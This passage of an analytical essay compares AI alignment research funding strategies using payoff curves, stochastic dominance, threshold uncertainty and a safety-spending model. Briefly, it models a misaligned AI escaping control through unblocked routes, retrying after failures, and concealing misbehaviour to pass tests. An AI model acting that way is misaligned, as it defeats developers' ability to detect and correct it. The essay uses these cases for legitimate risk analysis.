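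Subtly wrong concepts can still be useful. Newton's mechanics rests on ideas of space and time that Einstein replaced, but engineers used it to send people to the moon. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* suggests that an unfinished theory might also help by showing future AI systems what to work on.

The theorists can still rank ahead of the engineers when most of a program's value comes in its final years. In the two-program example with an arrival rate of 0.1, suppose each program produces part of its value at a steady pace over its first three quarters and the rest only on completion. The theorists rank first if the steady part is more than about 26% of the total. To prefer the engineers, the funder would have to believe that fifteen years of work on the theory would produce only about a quarter of its value, or less.

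## How partial credit can put the incremental agenda first

So far, the engineers have received full credit for finishing their tools, even if the tools leave most of the alignment problem unsolved. When credit is measured by the shared safety level, S, they receive it only for what the tools add to the overall safety of AI.

Suppose for now that nobody else contributes. The engineers are certain to finish in time, and their tools raise S to 0.3. The theorists have a 0.135 probability of finishing in time, which would raise S to 1; otherwise they add nothing. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) If S has to reach 1, the theorists have a 13.5% chance of making the world safe and the engineers have none. If value is proportional to S, the engineers' program is worth 0.30 and the theorists' is still worth 0.135.

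Partial credit therefore puts the engineers first here, although it put the theorists first when the funder judged each program by its own goal. In that comparison, the work that gained from partial credit was an interrupted theory. Here it is a finished set of tools that falls short of what the world needs. A funder can give credit for either, both or neither:

| | Unfinished theory adds nothing to S | Unfinished theory adds to S in proportion |
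| --- | --- | --- |
| S must reach 1 | Theory 0.135, tools 0 | Theory 0.135, tools 0 |
| Value is proportional to S | Theory 0.135, tools 0.30 | Theory 0.432, tools 0.30 |

The engineers lead in only one of the four cases. If value is proportional to S, they keep that lead as long as the theory's partial-credit share is below about 55%.

When an unfinished theory adds nothing, S can only end up at 0, 0.3 or 1, so the rest of the payoff curve doesn't matter. The engineers lead if a world at S = 0.3 is worth more than 13.5% of a fully safe one. Such a world is worth 9% under a payoff of S², which puts the theorists ahead, and 21.6% under the S-shaped curve 3S² − 2S³, which puts the engineers ahead.

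### A test for every payoff curve

A funder who does not know the payoff curve can still sometimes rank two agendas by comparing their chances of reaching each level of S. If one agenda is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, it has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. Its expected value is then at least as high under every payoff curve that never falls as S rises.

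This follows from the milestone sum, with levels of S in place of milestones. If one agenda is at least as likely as the other to reach each level, its total can't be lower. The converse also holds, because if the other agenda is more likely to reach even one level, it comes first under a threshold payoff at that level.

The engineers are certain to reach every level up to 0.3 and cannot go higher. The theorists have a 13.5% chance of reaching every level up to 1. The engineers are therefore more likely to reach any level up to 0.3, but less likely to reach any level above it, so neither agenda dominates. A ranking can reverse only if the two agendas' chances cross like this. When they do, the agenda that ranks first depends on which side of the crossing the threshold is on.

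The theorists would dominate only if they were certain to contribute at least 0.3 even if the deadline interrupted them. The engineers would dominate only if their tools had at least a 13.5% chance of raising S to 1. Agendas of the same kind are easier to rank. For example, a second engineering team with a 74% chance of reaching 0.3 ranks below the first team under every curve.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) illustrates dominance with two tickets on a coin toss. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The second ticket dominates because it offers the same chance of a larger prize, even though the first turns out better if the coin lands heads. Dominance can likewise rank two agendas that succeed in different circumstances. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people should choose that permits a dominated option, so a funder can rely on dominance without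 first settling how much risk to take.

The test also works when a single safety scale is too simple. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives a general version using "upper sets", which are sets of outcomes that include everything better than any of their members. The dominant option must be at least as likely as the other to produce an outcome in every such set. Suppose the funder scores monitoring and theory separately and will not trade one off against the other. The engineers are more likely to reach a high monitoring score, and the theorists are more likely to reach a high theory score, so neither can dominate. Putting both on one scale makes dominance easier to find, but only because someone has already decided how much theory a monitoring tool is worth.

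### Certain gains and gambles

The engineers can get a weaker guarantee if the payoff curve is concave, which means that each further rise in S is worth no more than the one before. To check for it, the funder caps outcomes at some level, counts anything higher as equal to the cap, and compares the averages. With a cap of 0.2, the engineers average 0.2 and the theorists 0.027. With a cap of 0.5, the averages are 0.3 and 0.068, and with no cap below 1, they are 0.3 and 0.135. The engineers are ahead at every cap, so they have second-order stochastic dominance, and every non-decreasing concave curve ranks them first. This works because any such curve can be built from pieces that rise steadily up to some level and then stay flat.

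If the theorists had a 40% chance of finishing, they would be ahead without a cap, and the engineers would lead under some concave curves but not all. For example, if progress beyond 0.3 were worth nothing, the engineers would lead by 0.3 to 0.12.

An agenda can dominate in either sense only if its average is at least as high as its rival's, but a higher average does not guarantee dominance. The engineers' average is more than twice the theorists', yet they lack first-order dominance. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) cites a proof that adding the spread, or any fixed number of similar summary statistics, is still not enough to establish dominance in general, so the funder needs to know the chance of reaching each level.

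When the payoff curve is convex, each equal rise in S adds more value than the one before, which makes gambles attractive. For example, suppose the choice is between a guaranteed S of 0.3 and a coin toss between 0.2 and 0.4. Under a payoff of S², the guaranteed level is worth 0.09 and the coin toss is worth 0.10 on average, because rising from 0.3 to 0.4 gains more than falling to 0.2 loses. Under the concave payoff √S, the guaranteed level is worth slightly more, at 0.548 compared with 0.540 for the coin toss.

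A threshold payoff encourages gambling below the required level and caution above it. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward, since losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, but a team that is a goal up would be foolish to do so. Second-order dominance is therefore a poor guide when only reaching the requirement counts. *Improved Mixing of Critical Hardcore Model* (2025), a mathematical paper on an unrelated problem, describes the same difficulty in a game with a series of choices, where a player who picks the second-order dominant option every time does not always get the best chance of winning.

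### Layers of protection and the one remaining hole

The case for a concave curve comes from safety engineering. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, every layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. Dung and Mai (2025) apply this model to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times.

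Suppose AI would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 40% if nobody did anything, and the engineers' tools prevent 30% of the failures that would lead to one. The tools reduce the risk to 28%. A second, independent set of the same quality reduces it to 19.6%, and a third to 13.7%, so each set removes less risk than the last. A finished theory would remove all the risk. If no tools are in place yet, a 13.5% chance of finishing the theory reduces the risk by an average of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first set of tools. Independent safeguards that are already in place shrink both gains by the same proportion, so they do not change the ranking.

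Layers that fail in the same circumstances give much less protection than layers that fail independently. If the failures in Dung and Mai's example were perfectly correlated, ten layers would fail together 10% of the time, as often as one layer alone. Now suppose that 4 of the 40 points of risk come from failures that no monitoring tool can catch but a finished theory would prevent, and that each set of tools still prevents 30% of the rest. The first set is still a much better investment than the theory. After seven sets, however, an eighth would remove 0.89 points and the theory 0.94, because only the theory addresses the failures that all the tools miss.

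Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see which failure conditions the techniques share. Three of the techniques take little effort to add to current training methods: training a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or under the supervision of a less capable AI or human. These three share almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. But they acknowledge that both could fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

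They reached these judgments by argument and describe them as exploratory. Their table lists conditions in which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate how often it would, so it doesn't provide the correlations a funder would need to calculate the risk that several techniques fail together. It does make it hard to assume that techniques fail independently. They conclude that research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. For example, suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% risk.

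The argument for an all-or-nothing curve is that a capable adversary looks for gaps in the defenses. Suppose a misaligned AI system could escape its developers' control by ten routes. The engineers' tools block three of them, and a finished theory would block all ten. If the system picks a route at random, the tools stop it 30% of the time. If it can find out which routes are open, the same tools never stop it. The theorists' program has a 13.5% chance of stopping it in either case. These are the values from the original example, 0.30 against 0.135 and 0 against 0.135.

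If the system can try even two different routes at random, the tools stop both attempts only 6.7% of the time, which is enough to put the theorists ahead. But if the first blocked attempt raises an alarm and the developers shut the system down, it gets only one try, and the tools are again worth 0.30. A funder deciding between the two payoff curves could ask whether the dangerous failures are likely to be accidents or deliberate attempts, whether the system can tell which protections are in place, and what happens after it fails once. The engineers' work may affect the answers, since tools for catching misbehaviour would raise the alarm.

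### What happens when agendas combine

The comparisons so far assume that the rest of the field contributes nothing. Suppose instead that another funder already pays the theorists, that unfinished theory adds to S in proportion to progress, and that S still has to reach 1. Alone, the theorists need all twenty years and have a 13.5% chance. If the engineers contribute 0.3, the theorists need only 0.7, which they reach in year fourteen, and the chance rises to 24.7%. The engineers' tools add 11 percentage points to the theorists' chance, though they would be worth nothing by themselves.

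A second team following the same twenty-year plan would add nothing, because the deadline would stop both teams at the same point. New money is therefore better spent on the engineers, even though the requirement is strict. This depends on the theorists' notes being usable. If an unfinished theory adds nothing to S, the tools have no partial progress to add to, and if the theory is finished, the tools are unnecessary.

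Under a proportional payoff, the two programs partly substitute for each other. The tools add 0.30 by themselves but only 0.24 alongside the theory, because S cannot exceed 1 and some of the combined work would take it past that limit. A proportional payoff with a ceiling can therefore make agendas less valuable together than the sum of their separate values, whereas a strict requirement can make them more valuable.

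A model from an online forum, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, extends this idea beyond technical research. It has three pillars: technical alignment, careful decisions about which systems to deploy, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy them. Success requires 100 points across the pillars, which might contribute 33, 33 and 34 points, or one might contribute 90 and the others 5 each.

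Suppose the three pillars have 60, 20 and 15 points, with coordination at 15, and the engineers' tools can add 5. The tools raise the total from 95 to 100, which turns failure into success. If coordination had earned only 5 points, the same tools would raise the total from 85 to 90 and achieve nothing. The value of a small technical gain therefore depends on what diplomats and company executives do.

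The points are not fully interchangeable, because the model generally requires at least a little progress on every pillar. Even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it. Progress on one pillar can also make another easier. In the model's example, a reliable way to read an AI system's mind earns 60 technical points and makes another 60 easy to earn on deployment decisions, because leaders could see whether a system was safe. Better monitoring tools might likewise help both pillars, in which case 0.3 underestimates their contribution. The model's author also wonders whether "50% success" means anything, and the same doubt applies to the scale from 0 to 1.

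The example also assumes that a finished theory is enough by itself. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that it may not be. AI that reliably follows human orders could spread to many groups, and whichever attacked first would probably win. If so, a complete theory might raise S only to 0.7, and under a strict requirement it would be worth nothing without work on coordination. An opposing view is that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly be enough, because governments that could coordinate that well could also agree not to build the dangerous systems. On that view, the two agendas are closer to substitutes, and the funder has less reason to support both.

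Nobody knows how much the rest of the field will contribute, and this can favour the engineers. Suppose the contribution is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and does not depend on how the two programs turn out. If S has to reach 1, the engineers' 0.3 is enough when everyone else contributes at least 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. The theorists' program still has only a 13.5% chance. The engineers are also more likely to bring the total to any lower level. For a level of 0.5, their chance is 80%, against 57% for the theorists. The engineers therefore have first-order dominance, which they lacked when the funder considered only the two programs.

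Tarsney proves more generally that, for payoffs without an upper limit, enough independent uncertainty about everything else makes the option with the higher average dominant, provided that the chance of background values does not shrink too quickly as they become more extreme. Dominance takes much more background uncertainty when an agenda's high average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous success. An unknown requirement can have a similar effect to an unknown contribution from the rest of the field, but the uncertainty has to cover the relevant range. If the rest of the field could contribute at most 0.5, the engineers could bring the total only to 0.8, and a requirement of 1 would put the theorists first again.

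The contributions of new and existing research may also be linked. Suppose there is an even chance that future AI systems will resemble today's. If they do, existing research will contribute 0.7 to total safety, S; otherwise it will contribute nothing. One new program would add 0.3 if the systems are similar, and another would add 0.4 if they are different. Considered separately, the second program dominates because it has the same chance of making a larger contribution. But if S has to reach 1, only the first program can succeed, and it does so half the time. The funder therefore has to apply the dominance test to total safety, including the contributions of everyone else's work.

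Dung and Mai give the opposite advice for layered protection, where any one working layer can prevent a disaster and the funder wants a new technique to work when the existing ones fail. If safety needs several contributions at once, a technique that works only when the others fail may never be enough, and the funder should prefer one that succeeds when they do.

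## How uncertainty about the threshold turns a step into a curve

A funder who believes that AI safety has a threshold probably does not know where it is. The shared safety level might have to reach 0.4 or 0.9, and the theory might become useful after eight years of work or only after twenty. The funder has to average the payoff over these possibilities, and that average rises gradually with more work even though the payoff itself is a step.

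Owen Cotton-Barratt described this effect in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His model covers one-off problems, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or proving a famous conjecture. Each problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. The expected payoff from a given amount of resources is therefore the probability that the difficulty is no greater than that amount.

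Cotton-Barratt gives a reason for withholding credit from partial solutions. Researchers can often split a problem into smaller questions, but if one of these contains nearly all the difficulty, answering the others hardly helps.

### Two ways of being unsure

If a funder can't even guess the order of magnitude of the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of resources as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. This is a log-uniform distribution. If x is the smallest amount of work that could be enough and y is the largest that could be necessary, the chance of success by the time the field has done z is

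ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose alignment needs between 100 and 10,000 person-years of research, and the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. (These numbers and the others below are invented for illustration.) A thousand person-years then has a 50% chance of being enough, because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one. Each doubling adds 15 percentage points (ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 0.15), so going from 100 to 200 person-years helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

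Another funder might think the requirement is equally likely to be any number of person-years from 0 to 10,000. The chance of success is then the share of the 10,000 that the field has completed, which is the proportional payoff.

| Person-years completed | Chance of success if every doubling from 100 to 10,000 is equally likely | Chance of success if every number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely |
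| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 15% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 65% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The same reasoning applies within a single program. If the theory becomes fully useful at some unknown point in its twenty years, and every point is equally likely, a half-finished theory has a 50% chance of being enough. At an arrival rate of 0.1, the program is worth 0.43, the same as with proportional credit. Any payoff curve that rises from 0 to 1 can represent a belief about an unknown threshold. The S-shaped curve, for example, suits a funder who thinks the threshold is probably near the middle of the program.

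Uncertainty about the completion time can also raise the theorists' chance of finishing before the deadline, as random stage lengths did. If the theory could take anywhere from 2 to 200 years, with each doubling equally likely, it has a 27% chance of being finished in time, compared with 14% if it takes exactly 20 years.

Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range should contain more than 30% of the probability. The illustration fails because the range from 100 to 1,000 person-years contains half. To pass, a range starting at 100 person-years would have to extend beyond 200,000, and each doubling would then add at most about 9 percentage points.

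The log-uniform curve is also wrong if the funder knows that part of the work is unavoidable. If a problem includes a predictable task that takes 1,000 units of work, fewer than 1,000 units can't solve it, however uncertain the rest is. Soares's 25-year chunks of research would have this effect. A funder who accepts his numbers should expect no chance of success in the first 24 years.

### A near miss is still a miss

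A smooth expected payoff does not make partial success valuable. Suppose the field completes 1,000 person-years of work before transformative AI arrives. Before the requirement is known, the funder could reasonably value that work at 0.5. But if the requirement turns out to be 1,100, the work is worth nothing, whereas under a proportional payoff it would be worth 91% of the full value.

A funder who makes a single choice and cares only about expected value can ignore this difference. It matters if somebody can find out where the threshold is, since a proportional payoff has no threshold to find. Under an all-or-nothing payoff, a field that plans to stop at 1,000 person-years would benefit greatly from learning that it needs 1,100.

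The smoothing also requires real doubt about whether the existing work is enough. A mathematician who is three lemmas short of a proof has no such doubt, even if nobody can tell how hard the lemmas are.

The funder still learns from failure, as in Wu's model. If 1,000 person-years have failed to solve the problem, the funder can rule out every lower requirement. The next doubling then has a 30% chance of success, up from 15% before work began. That increase depends on the assumed ceiling of 10,000 person-years. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling and gives the next doubling the same chance of success however much work has already failed.

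Both distributions assume a solution exists. When a reader raised this point, Cotton-Barratt replied that the funder could multiply the value of the work by the chance the problem is solvable. Suppose that chance starts at 50%. After 1,000 person-years without success, it falls to one third, and the next doubling of work has a 10% chance of succeeding, which is still higher than the 7.5% the funder would have given that same doubling at the start.

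In reply to another reader, Cotton-Barratt agreed that all-or-nothing success is not always a good model. His follow-up essay deals with whole fields that contain many different problems. He argues that the logarithmic curve describes such a field's actual results as well as expectations, because the field solves its easy problems early and its hard ones late. One of his examples is that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace while resources for drug research have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though he acknowledges that it may have other causes.

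A new drug is usually useful on its own, but a solution to one alignment problem may not be. Suppose alignment consists of ten problems, each independently needing between 100 and 10,000 person-years of work. If the field puts 1,000 person-years into each and has an even chance of solving it, the field should expect to solve five. But if safety requires all ten, the chance of success is about 0.1%.

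### How much work alignment might need

An essay from early 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tries to put numbers on the difficulty of alignment. It uses a scale devised by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science) to "impossible".

The essay estimates that people have spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety. It puts the work of making steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million. Most of these estimates came from AI models, which disagreed substantially about the amount of AI safety work. The essay concludes that alignment is harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo.

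If the field has done 10,000 person-years of work and the total required is between 10,000 and 3.5 million, with each doubling in that range equally likely to reach it, then doubling the work done has about a 12% chance of being enough. The essay's guess is that alignment is 10% to 20% done.

Extra person-years would help little if alignment, like P versus NP, depends on a conceptual breakthrough that very few people are working towards. The author doubts that it does, because safety in most fields comes from painstakingly adding precautions and fixing gaps. Even so, the author thinks alignment research is unlikely to finish in time at its present rate of growth.

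### Agreeing about progress while disagreeing about the odds

In a 2022 online discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared his own estimate of the risk from AI, 20%, with the 99% he took to be Yudkowsky's. He said that a major success on a problem they both considered important might reduce his estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

These changes are similar when measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Christiano's odds of a good outcome rise from 4 to 9, and Yudkowsky's from 1/99 to 1/49, so both roughly double. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, rise by 0.81 for Christiano and 0.70 for Yudkowsky. They can therefore nearly agree about how much the research helped, even though Christiano sees a gain of ten percentage points and Yudkowsky a gain of one.

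A comment in the same discussion explains when this agreement should occur. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds a requirement c. The quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. If its average is a and its spread is s, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − c)/s)).

The log-odds of success are then (a − c)/s. Research that raises the average quality by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds, wherever the requirement is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about c will agree about this gain.

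They should still disagree about how much the research is worth. A small gain in log-odds raises the chance of success by approximately that gain times p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. The same gain therefore raises the chance most when p is 50%, by about 25 times as much as when p is 1%.

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) had earlier suggested there might be a scale on which people should be willing to pay the same amount for each step of risk reduction. It tentatively considered log-odds but made no real case for them. Christiano's example counts against using them this way. The same research produces both a one-point gain and a ten-point gain, but if the goal is survival, the ten-point gain is worth ten times as much.

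Another commenter noticed that maximising average log-odds could also lead people to take bad gambles and refuse good ones. For example, an even chance of a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%, but the guarantee has higher average log-odds. One reply was that log-odds are only a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve their chances, and that the long-term aim is still to maximise the probability of survival.

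### The position of the curve decides the ranking

The logistic curve can replace the step in the shared-level example, where the engineers were certain to raise S from 0 to 0.3 and the theorists had a 13.5% chance of raising it to 1. Let the chance that AI is safe enough at level S be 1/(1 + e^(−10(S − m))), where the midpoint m is the level at which this chance is 50%. With a steepness of 10, the chance rises from 10% to 90% over a little less than half of the scale. The table shows how much each agenda adds to the chance of a good outcome.

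| Midpoint | Theory | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.129 | 0.453 |
| 0.48 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
| 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.119 | 0.006 |

The theory's value hardly changes, because a finished theory takes S past all these midpoints. The tools add 3 to the log-odds at every midpoint, which multiplies the odds of success by about 20. This raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% when the midpoint is 0.3, but only from 0.03% to 0.7% when it is 0.8.

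This example also confirms that average log-odds are a poor way to choose between agendas. A finished theory adds 10 to the log-odds, so a 13.5% chance of one adds 1.35 on average, while the tools add 3. A funder who maximised average log-odds would choose the engineers at every midpoint, including 0.8, where the theorists add almost twenty times as much to the chance of a good outcome.

A funder who is unsure about the midpoint should lean towards the engineers. Suppose the midpoint is either 0.3, if alignment is easy, or 0.8, if it is hard. Funding the engineers gains far more in the easy case than it loses in the hard one, so the funder should choose the theorists only with at least about 74% confidence that alignment is hard.

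Greater uncertainty within a single curve has the same effect, because it flattens the curve. If the midpoint is 0.8 but the steepness is only 2, the tools add 0.101 and the theory adds 0.058. Even a finished theory would have only a 60% chance of being enough. A strong case for the theorists therefore requires believing that there is a threshold and having some confidence that it is high.

### Where people think the world stands

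In April 2022, Yudkowsky put humanity near the bottom of the curve. He wrote that its prospects were so poor that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested measuring projects by how much they add to the log-odds of survival, partly to help people stay motivated when the probability barely moves.

The bottom of a logistic curve is convex, which normally favours gambles. Yudkowsky warned against using this to justify desperate schemes, which he thought usually did harm. He also thought that people who repeatedly assumed away bad news would end up planning for a world that didn't exist. He preferred work that prepared people to take advantage of unexpected good news.

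He later became more pessimistic about what research could achieve. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as saying that 30 to 50 years of hard work would no longer be enough unless human intelligence was enhanced first, because existing institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, even the theorists' twenty-year program is too short, and a funder may do better to support efforts to delay advanced AI. He and Soares still considered disaster nearly certain in their 2025 book.

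Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2023. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the alignment field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He thought that AI systems around human level might be easy to align, and that simple measures might work well, such as training some AI systems to point out dangers in others. He also observed that successful projects often look like a mess up close. He believed that modest improvements in research, security and safety standards can all make a difference.

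Part of Karnofsky's optimism came from how companies trained AI at the time. Models learned mostly by predicting human text, with little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. He expected companies to use more reinforcement learning and thought this would increase the danger. They have since done so, which weakens that part of his argument.

The philosopher William MacAskill took a similar position in response to the 2025 book. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 40% and recommended pursuing many measures that each help a little. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also places the world on a part of the curve where effort changes the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, published in early 2026, quotes his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international coordination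 and substantial investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Other researchers' views have moved towards the top of the curve. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The previous month, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects current methods to be enough, left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

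Extra research achieves less near the top of the curve, just as it does near the bottom. At a risk of 6.5%, the middle of Dalrymple's new range, a small gain in log-odds reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as it would at 45%. But the remaining risk is large enough to justify a lot of work. Reducing it from 6% to 5% has the same expected benefit as reducing it from 99% to 98%.

### Whether people can correct their failures

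Much of this disagreement is about whether developers will get more than one attempt. Suppose a method of aligning AI works 30% of the time. If the first failure is fatal, developers have a 30% chance of success. If they notice each failure, survive it and try again, five independent attempts give them an 83% chance of at least one success. Retries therefore lower the midpoint of the curve, which helps the engineers.

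Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can learn from many failures. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building one takes so much capital, models improve relatively slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also argues that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as their models improve. His colleague Evan Hubinger values experiments that deliberately produce misaligned models, because researchers can test which remedies work on those models.

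According to Transformer, Yudkowsky still fears that there is too little time for this process before AI reaches human level. Several people who are encouraged by it have doubts about what happens afterwards. Leike says current alignment research is on "easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger considers overseeing systems smarter than people the crucial unsolved problem, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. One reason for concern, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is that a system more powerful than people has many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it is doing.

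Retrying helps only if developers can detect a failure and can still fix it. A system that conceals its misbehaviour could pass every test, and one that escapes control could leave developers no chance to try again. When failures can't be fixed, each new generation of AI adds to the total risk. If each of ten successive generations has an independent 10% chance of failing irrecoverably, the chance of getting through all ten is about 35%.

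Success with current models is some evidence for the optimists, since researchers once doubted that AI could learn human values at all. It is much weaker evidence about whether failures will stay visible and correctable in systems smarter than the people overseeing them. A funder could accept all the recent good news about alignment and still believe the threshold for those systems is high.

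## An S-shaped payoff in a model of safety spending

Funders have to decide when to spend their money as well as what to support. Spending early helps if the deadline comes soon, but if it comes late, savings will have grown and can pay for more research. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice with an S-shaped payoff curve.

### From money to a chance of success

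In the model, one funder controls all the money committed to reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A simplified version leaves out influence. If M is the funder's money, r its growth rate, x the yearly spending and R the stock of research, then

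dM/dt = rM − x and dR/dt = x^η.

Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research that year. Spending ten years' budget in one year would produce about a fifth as much research as spreading it out, so the funder has a reason not to rush.

In the full model, research and influence combine into a single number called preparedness, S. It plays the same role as the shared safety level but has no upper limit. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

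1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance and l is the steepness. This is the same logistic curve that can represent uncertainty about a threshold. The funder wants to maximise its average over all possible arrival dates,

∫ p(t) e^(−dt) / (1 + e^(−l(S(t) − S₀))) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. The discount rate, d, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At the 2% rate in the model, a success in 2040 counts for 70% as much as one in 2022.

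The outcome is still all or nothing, and partial preparedness has value only because it improves the odds of a good outcome. Funders who think that in half of all cases AI will go well or badly whatever anyone does can apply the curve to the other half. This halves the value of all spending but leaves the best schedule unchanged.

The model has an S-shaped payoff for the field and a binary outcome, but it doesn't penalize a program that the deadline interrupts. Money spent on research adds to the stock immediately, so each program gets credit for unfinished work.

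### Why harder alignment can mean faster or slower spending

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three forecasts. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The third column, calculated from their inputs, shows how much preparedness would have to rise to give a 50% chance of success.

| Alignment | Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | Extra preparedness for a 50% chance | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
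| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Harder alignment calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come soon, but slower spending if it is likely to come late. (For the hard case with a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer also give figures of 6.5% and 9%, both well below the 15% for the easy case.) In the model, the funder's money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run, so the low rates amount to saving.

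They don't explain this reversal, but the curve suggests a reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the funder can afford two units of preparedness to divide between this decade and the next, that preparedness fades too quickly to carry over, and that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in one decade and a 40% chance in the other.

If alignment is easy, the chance of success is 18% with no preparation, 82% with one unit and 99% with two. Putting one unit into each decade gives an 82% chance overall, while putting both into the decade when advanced AI is more likely to arrive gives 67%. The funder should therefore spend roughly half the money now, whichever decade is more likely.

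If alignment is hard, spending one unit gives a 5% chance of success and spending two gives 50%. Splitting the money evenly between the two decades gives a 5% chance overall, while spending it all in the decade when AGI is more likely to arrive gives 30%. In this case, the funder should spend everything now if AGI will probably come this decade and save everything for the next decade if it will probably come then.

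On the lower part of the curve, each unit of preparedness makes the next one more valuable, so the funder does better to concentrate spending on the likeliest dates and give up on the others. The funder should rush if it can reach the steep part before the likely deadline, and save if it can reach it only later. Preparedness fades more slowly in the actual model than in this example. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and research loses about 3% a year.

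A funder may also have too little money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer advise spending at a steadier rate if preparedness would stay on the flat part throughout this century. The choice of schedule may then hardly matter. Their best schedule improves on spending a constant 4% a year by only 1.55% in the hard case with a 2050 median, compared with 39.3% in the medium case with a 2030 median.

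A funder who concentrates spending in one period does worse if the forecast of when AGI will arrive is wrong. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken forecast. The gains were largest when alignment was hard and the funder had been wrongly confident that AGI would come soon. They were smallest when alignment was easy, probably because the funder would do well on any schedule.

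### What a larger budget achieves

Cook and Corlouer also varied the funder's starting money, which they estimated at $4 billion. The middle column gives the model's average chance of success after discounting, so the undiscounted chances would be higher. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain per extra $1 billion, compared with the row above |
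| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 million | 0.044 | |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.133 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.049 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 0.035 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.008 |

The payoff curve is S-shaped in preparedness, but the returns to money diminish from the first row to the last. A tenth of the budget yields more than a tenth of the whole budget's payoff, even after subtracting the roughly 0.03 that the funder would get with almost no money. This is probably because extra spending in any one year buys less and less research, and because averaging over many arrival dates smooths the curve.

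The S-shape still affects the timing. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the money should spend a larger share of it early to reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while one with a tenth of the money should save and try to reach it later.

### Betting on a late deadline

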